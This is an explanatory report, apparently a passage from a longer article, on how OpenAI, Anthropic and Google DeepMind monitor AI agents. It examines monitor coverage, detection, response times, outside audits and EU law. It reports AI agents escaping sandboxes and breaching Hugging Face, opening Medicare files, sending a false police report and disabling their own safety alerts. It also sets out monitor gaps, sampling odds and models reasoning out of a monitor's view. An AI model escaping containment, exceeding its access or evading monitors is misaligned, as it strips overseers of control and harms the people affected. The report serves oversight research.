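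**Layer 2** is an investigating agent. It can read the available transcripts from the monitored agent's whole history, check what an evaluation was meant to test, reconstruct the order of events, and run its own code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses two kinds. Security investigators look for incidents that may need immediate intervention, such as unauthorised access to a system. Alignment investigators look for behaviour that deserves research even if it poses no immediate danger.

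OpenAI uses **Layer 3** for sensitive work such as evaluations, reinforcement learning and internal coding. This layer compares the agent's transcript with other evidence, including network logs, other system records and information from earlier incidents. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. Some critical alerts can also pause the work automatically.

The extra context matters because much of what OpenAI's agents do in a security test would look alarming anywhere else. Suppose an agent tries to break into a server. The probe flags the run, and the reviewer finds that the agent was assigned to break into a server. The investigator checks whether this server belonged to the test, then uses the network logs to determine whether the connection stayed inside the isolated environment or went out to the internet.

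The logs probably contribute most to a reliable final decision, because the model doesn't write them. The system under suspicion produces the reasoning, tool calls and explanations, so an error or a false statement can affect several of them. A network log can contradict all of them, but it only records that a connection took place, and somebody still has to judge whether it was harmful. For the accounts agent, the log would show an ordinary connection to the bank.

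OpenAI has also tried to avoid training its models to hide misconduct. When a monitor flags a training example, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. This preserves the evidence, but an undetected flaw in the reward continues to encourage the misconduct until somebody fixes it.

OpenAI runs an adapted version for some outside customers, which does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where the customer's software supports it, the system can pause a conversation and ask the user to review it, and business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. If the accounts department used such a service, its own staff would have to deal with the false alarms. NDTV Profit's account gives no detection or false-alarm rate for any layer, so the department couldn't estimate how many false alarms to expect.

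### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

The misconduct monitors were not active in the evaluations where the July incident began. To find out what they would have done, OpenAI ran the recorded behaviour through the expanded system. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes the warning would have given responders time to intervene before the models reached external services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

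The replay has some value because the misconduct was real, lasted many hours and involved many agents, which would be hard to stage. If the system had missed this misconduct, nobody could have trusted it with a similar case. But the system's success is much weaker evidence than a failure would have been.

OpenAI already knew what had happened and had strengthened the system because of it. Developers who have studied an incident may adjust prompts, thresholds and investigative tools to fit it, even unintentionally. A fair test would use cases the developers hadn't seen. One success is also weak evidence of the detection rate, since a system that caught only half of such incidents would pass a single test half the time.

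A recording also leaves out much of what determines whether a warning is useful. Responders to a live alert don't know that it concerns a major incident, and it may arrive among many false alerts. A replay of one incident can't measure how many other alerts the same settings would have produced that day, and the recorded agents can't react to the monitoring or to an attempt to stop them. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the result.

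OpenAI's other example is better evidence because the staff didn't know the answer beforehand and the alert led them to act while the training run was still under way. In September, during a live run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But this is a single success that OpenAI chose to describe, and OpenAI gave no count of the incidents the system missed.

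According to The Indian Express, Anthropic similarly said that its internal systems would have immediately flagged the attempted attack by Mythos 5. Without a published test, this claim is weaker evidence than OpenAI's replay.

An outside evaluator could answer much of this question by holding the monitor's settings constant, inserting unfamiliar incidents into ordinary traffic without telling the response team, and publishing how many incidents the monitor caught and how many false alarms it raised.

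### Reading the reasoning while it lasts

Even a well-tested monitor may become less effective as the models it watches change. In July 2025, 41 researchers from leading AI companies and research institutions published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called the ability to read a model's reasoning a "new and fragile" opportunity for safety. They recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect this ability, as Galetti (2026) recounts in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*.

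The case for monitoring a model's written reasoning is that when a problem is too hard to solve in one step, the model has to write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read. Developers don't have to design this into the model, so monitors can use it with little extra work while it lasts. But better models can solve harder problems without writing anything down, and nothing requires their reasoning to remain in ordinary language.

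In its May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, AISI judged that existing techniques largely worked well for the systems of the time, but identified more than twenty ways the techniques could become less effective. OpenAI has published some of its monitorability tests so that other developers can track monitorability in their own models, and has added results for several of its older models.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did worse on these tests than its predecessors. The critical commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. OpenAI compared a monitor that reads only the reasoning, one that reads only actions and outputs, and one that reads everything. It reported that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models. Astra also reasons in fewer words, which leaves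 less for a monitor to read.

This decline comes partly from models' ability to do more without written reasoning, which gives the monitor less evidence, and to control their reasoning when asked, which could in principle let them keep evidence out of it. In the system card's tests on chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

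OpenAI warned that similar declines in future models would soon leave it with "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misconduct. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that confidence should already have fallen, because the company also relied on reading Astra's reasoning when it assessed how well the model behaves. This objection is reasonable for conclusions that depend on the reasoning alone, but it is weaker for monitoring in use, where OpenAI's monitors also read actions. The commentary accepts that most of the worst actions remain visible to an action monitor, and that action monitors reportedly work better on Astra than on its predecessors.

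OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability, but *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for capability alone to explain. One possible contributor is recurrent depth, a design that passes data through some of the same layers several times before the model writes a token. OpenAI considers its effect in Astra minimal.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) offers some support for both explanations. Models that got better at predicting text during their initial training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor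 through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

AISI's tests also support this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the report, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes.

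The 40-minute figure may be too high. When AISI earlier estimated about 30 minutes for Astra's system card, it cautioned that some of the problems might have appeared in the model's training. Even a much smaller gain would continue the trend. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, so the decline is not limited to one developer.

Monitors are also becoming harder to test because models increasingly consider whether they are being evaluated. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs. A detection rate measured on a model that suspects a test may not hold when the model believes its work is real.

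In AISI's tests, recent models have evaded monitors more often than earlier ones. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports two cases from real coding work in October, which OpenAI could not yet explain. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

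A monitor of reasoning may miss a harmful payment by the accounts agent. Breaking into another company's servers takes many steps, which even a capable model may have to plan in writing, but paying a thief takes one decision, which a model can make without written reasoning. The department should therefore not depend on a monitor of reasoning for its payments, and should put more weight on the payee rule and on a monitor of actions.

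Probes, which OpenAI is investigating as an alternative, might replace some of the lost evidence because they don't depend on what the model writes. But a developer has to train each probe on known examples, whereas reading a model's reasoning is useful mainly because it can reveal misconduct nobody had thought to look for.

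## How much of the conduct is watched, and how soon is a problem found?

A monitor provides evidence only about the activity it examines. Suppose the accounts department's monitor reviews every payment request but never receives the agent's emails. If the agent emails a competitor's price list to a supplier, the monitor won't flag it, however good it is at judging payments.

Let c be the share of harmful actions that reach the monitor, and d the share of those that it recognises. Then

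share of harmful actions caught = c × d

A monitor that receives 94% of harmful actions and recognises 90% of those catches about 85%. However, coverage figures usually refer to all traffic, and they match the share of harmful actions the monitor receives only if harm is as common in monitored traffic as elsewhere. If 94% of traffic were monitored but half of the harmful actions occurred in the other 6%, the same monitor would catch only 45%. Such a concentration is plausible, since the Hugging Face incident began in evaluations where OpenAI's misconduct monitors were not active.

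A gap in coverage can also look like good behaviour. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, Anthropic's filters for exchanges about biological weapons were off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The setting that turned the filters off also stopped the system from logging their alerts. In that time, contractors from a pool of about 50,000 had about 133 million exchanges on these platforms.

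Anthropic still had the exchanges, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 screen all of them afterwards. The model flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards, and 62 from elsewhere. People read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests, and found a handful of ambiguous conversations but no clearly worrying misuse. This is fairly reassuring about the past, but the screening came too late to block anything. Anthropic concluded that similar problems it doesn't yet know about are now more likely.

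### What developers disclose

Developers monitor their own employees' agents, their training runs and evaluations, and their customers' traffic. Good coverage in one of these settings implies little about the others. Diario TI (2026) compared what three developers had disclosed by 30 October 2026, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added broader claims in November:

| Developer | Employees' agents | Training and evaluations | Customers |
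|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All internal Codex traffic and, by November, all internal deployments that use tools | Every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | Tool use by models above its critical threshold for cyber risk; by November, "most" external settings |
| Anthropic | Review of transcripts afterwards, for some traffic only in a 0.2% sample | A separate monitor that checks training data for reward hacking | No figures |
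| Google DeepMind | A prototype that reviewed about a million coding tasks | No figures | No figures |

These are the companies' own descriptions, and they are hard to compare. OpenAI doesn't put a number on "most". Anthropic says most of its high-risk internal use happens where monitors are active, but publishes no percentages. Google DeepMind based a live monitor of its agent Gemini Spark on its prototype, but hasn't said which parts of its wider plan are in use.

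For OpenAI's customers, coverage also depends on which programming interface their software uses. According to Diario TI, the monitor covers tool requests made through the Responses API but not through Chat Completions. If the accounts department's program used Chat Completions, this monitor would not review the agent's conduct, and the department would have to rely on its own checks.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which two non-profit AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined an older version of OpenAI's internal monitoring system, as it stood on 21 July. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, the two groups estimated that monitoring was meant to cover about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on models at least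 as strong as GPT-5.5.

The researchers called this traffic "eligible", but errors, overload or bugs could still prevent its review, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal Codex agent traffic was eligible. METR estimated that around 10% of the eligible Codex traffic went unmonitored between May and July. If both estimates are right, monitors reviewed about 89% of Codex traffic in that period (0.992 × 0.9).

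In March, OpenAI had said that less than 0.1% of coding-agent traffic fell outside its monitor's coverage. This figure and METR's concern different months, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But a developer can easily overstate its coverage if it counts the traffic it meant to monitor instead of the traffic it reviewed. METR's figure is very uncertain because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to calculate it. OpenAI fixed the cause of the gap during the exercise.

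The estimates also exclude agents on OpenAI's research inference service. METR could not determine how much traffic the service carried, so nobody can calculate a coverage percentage for the whole company.

### What a 0.2% sample can find

Anthropic's 0.2% figure applies only to part of its internal traffic. Diario TI attributes the figure to the company's August 2026 risk report, which uses data up to 15 July. Diario TI doesn't give the size of that part or explain how Anthropic draws the sample. The unauthorised actions in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations took place in this sampled traffic.

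If a monitor reviews each transcript with probability s, independently of the others, the chance that it reviews at least one of n harmful transcripts is

P = 1 − (1 − s)^n

With s = 0.002, this gives:

| Harmful transcripts | Chance that at least one is in the sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 347 | 50% |
| 1,497 | 95% |

The monitor also has to recognise the harm when it reads the transcript. If it recognised 90% of the harmful transcripts it read, there would have to be 385 harmful transcripts, instead of 347, for a 50% chance of catching at least one. OpenAI samples 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag. At that rate, if there were ten harmful transcripts, the sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one.

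The assumption that transcripts are sampled independently also matters. An incident involving hundreds of agents produces hundreds of transcripts, so the sample is more likely to include at least one. But if the system selected whole projects instead, the sample might include all of an incident's transcripts or none.

A small sample is much better at revealing common problems than rare ones. Out of a million transcripts, a 0.2% sample contains about 2,000. If the model ignored a user's restrictions in 1% of the million, the sample would contain about 20 examples. If reviewers found no harm in the sample, the 3/n bound would still allow a harm rate of up to 0.15%, or 1,500 harmful transcripts in the million. So a clean sample of this size is weak evidence that no serious incident has occurred.

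A developer could get more from the same number of reviews by choosing transcripts according to risk. Suppose 20,000 of the million transcripts come from agents with internet access, including all ten harmful ones. If the developer used its 2,000 reviews on this group, it would read a tenth of the group and have a 65% chance of reading at least one harmful transcript. But it would learn nothing about the other 980,000, so it should still review some transcripts at random to look for harm in the groups it considers safe.

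### From the first harmful act to the people affected

After a harmful act, software or a person must detect it, someone must judge whether the alarm is real, the company must stop the activity, and the people affected must learn about it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a common arrangement for the first steps, in which a monitor reviews transcripts after the agent has acted, and people examine the flagged cases and decide how to respond. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), OpenAI's internal system worked this way in March 2026, reviewing coding sessions only after they had ended.

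OpenAI's quickest published detection was of the September escape during a training run, which monitors flagged within 15 minutes and a person began to review three minutes later. According to Business Today, the model had exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system computers use to look up website addresses. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models to strengthen their containment. The Tribune reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later. None of these accounts gives the time when OpenAI cut the connection, so the 18 minutes measure how soon review began, not when the activity stopped.

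The Medicare case took far longer. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. Bot Mutiny reports that the model had reached four government systems, and that the notice arrived nearly three months later in an email to a public inbox. A faster monitor could have shortened the time until OpenAI knew, but it would not have shortened the wait between August and September, which depended on how quickly the company decided to tell the government.

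Two cases at Anthropic also show that detecting a problem can take much longer than responding to it. In April 2026, contractors at a data-labelling firm obtained a key that gave them unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, a non-public model. The access lasted several weeks, but Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of hearing about it from an outsider. On 18 July, an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The company discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and disclosed a set of such incidents on 9 October.

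These delays probably make detection look faster than it is, because they come only from cases that somebody eventually found. The companies also largely decide which cases to publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, introduced a voluntary process for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports covering the previous six months.

### The time a response takes

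How soon OpenAI's monitors can raise an alarm depends partly on how often they run. They check advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Diario TI reports that the highest-priority alerts usually reach the responsible teams within 15 minutes.

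Somebody also needs to act on an alert. OpenAI notifies responders at any hour only for alerts from its most advanced training, because false alarms make this impractical for everything else. It sends alerts from other monitored traffic only during working hours, and keeps them switched off for internal Codex traffic. An alert restricted to working hours that came up at six on a Friday evening might wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

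A research job can be stopped quickly once a person or a monitor decides to stop it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI announced in November. Each research job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After an instruction to stop, the model can produce output for at most another 35 seconds, because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests for output by default, so jobs don't keep running unsupervised.

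Under the limits planned for an advanced training run, the model could continue for roughly an hour and a quarter if a check came after 30 minutes, the alert took another 15, nobody answered for 30 and the shutdown took 35 seconds. That is far shorter than 72 days, and would often be fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes many hours, such as the one on Hugging Face. It would be too slow to save the accounts department's £4,000, which leaves the bank in seconds, and a shutdown can't recall an email that the agent has already sent.

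Actions like these need to be checked before they run. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that Anthropic now does this in its evaluations. A classifier checks for attempts to escape or to reach the internet unexpectedly. When it finds one, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and notifies a person. This prevents the harm if the classifier recognises the attempt, but the classifier can use only the information available at that moment. A later review can also consider the consequences, so it is still useful where a live check exists.

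### What outside evaluators can establish

Google DeepMind proposes to measure monitoring by its coverage, its ability to detect misconduct and its response time. An outside evaluator could test each separately. Most of the evidence so far is about coverage.

The two researchers had unusually deep access in the OpenAI exercise. They could read the company's code, the monitor's prompts and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen employees. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had an escort and worked on OpenAI's devices. AI companies worry that such evaluators could take secrets to competitors.

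OpenAI received a 61-page report, the leaders of METR and Redwood received a 38-page version that OpenAI had redacted, and the public received a short summary. OpenAI could remove whatever it judged confidential, and METR had no independent right to describe what OpenAI removed. METR endorses every finding it published, so the published findings are credible, but readers can't tell how much the redactions matter.

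The exercise also did not establish whether OpenAI had solved the problems. The company first told METR that it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards. METR had not checked this, and Diario TI reports that METR corrected its summary a week later because one fix was still under way. Evaluators have good reason to return after the fixes, both to check them and because monitoring coverage can lapse. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents turned off monitoring alerts during two coding tasks.

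Control Room could make future audits of coverage much easier. A research job can't obtain output from a model without an identification number, so OpenAI should have a list of all such jobs. An evaluator could compare this list with the jobs that the monitors reviewed to find any they missed, but would first have to confirm that there is no other route to the models. This would provide the total that METR lacked for the research inference service, although it wouldn't cover employees' or customers' use outside that infrastructure.

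To test detection, an evaluator has to attempt or imitate misconduct. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes a pilot of this kind in July 2026, in which Apollo tested Anthropic's auto mode, which decides whether a Claude Code agent may take its next action. Apollo is also building its own monitor for coding agents. High coverage would be of little use if such a test showed that the monitor missed most attacks, because the share of harm caught is coverage multiplied by the detection rate (c × d).

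An evaluator could measure response time by staging an incident and recording when the monitor raises an alert, when a person reads it and when the activity stops. METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report found that human review at Anthropic lagged by days. It also concluded that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards. That may not hold as models improve, so the quality of the monitoring will matter more.

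### Official guidance and legal duties

The obstacles that Rao and colleagues collected for NIST help explain why coverage figures are so incomplete. One is that activity is hard to log across distributed infrastructure. In the accounts case, the provider records the model's requests, the department's program records what it executed, and the bank records the payments, so nobody can calculate total coverage without combining the three. Other obstacles are that companies share too little information about incidents, data and the components of their models, and struggle to hire qualified staff and expand their systems quickly.

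Rao and colleagues do not specify who should monitor, how often, or how much of the work people should check. Their report sets no minimum coverage or maximum delay, so a company can't use it to show that its monitoring is sufficient. It does record that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

The EU AI Act regulates systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must monitor its operation, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, according to a documented plan.

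These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Even then, the three articles won't require a monitor to review any particular share of a system's activity. An operator could keep every log for six months and read very few of them. An agent that only pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk, so the accounts department would have to set its own standard. The Act mostly exempts development before a system reaches the market, which would exclude many of the training runs OpenAI now monitors.

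### Privacy and cost

Monitoring more of an agent's conduct means that software, and sometimes people, read more of what others have written. The accounts agent's transcripts, for example, contain suppliers' bank details, employees' names and confidential prices. Some customers have agreements that OpenAI will keep none of their data, and OpenAI respects these even though they can limit the context its monitor has.

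Deleting data quickly protects customers from leaks and misuse, but it removes the chance to discover a failure later. If Anthropic had deleted the 133 million contractor exchanges, it could not have checked whether anybody had exploited the gap. A reasonable compromise for the accounts department would be to keep complete records of payments and approvals, and delete records of whatever else the agent read much sooner. The department could then investigate a theft without keeping a second copy of every email.

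False alarms strengthen the objection that reviewing everything costs too much. If monitors wrongly flag 1% of harmless runs, extending coverage from 500,000 runs to a million adds about 5,000 false alarms. OpenAI already restricts its alerts because of false alarms, so reviewing more traffic would help only if the company could also check the additional alerts.

Using a weaker monitor to save money may mean missing more cases. OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna, though it says this was partly because it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. Giving a monitor more to read doesn't always improve detection. In an incident with Mythos 5, METR found that a monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning but only about 1% when it could, perhaps because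 the reasoning gave justifications for the actions.

Full coverage is easiest to justify for training runs and for employees' agents that can use tools, because customers' privacy is rarely at stake, the models may be new and poorly understood, and the developer itself can stop the work. Reviewing all customer traffic is harder to justify. The accounts department could instead have its own program check every payment and have a monitor review a sample of the agent's harmless-looking work, with a higher sampling rate for emails that leave the company.
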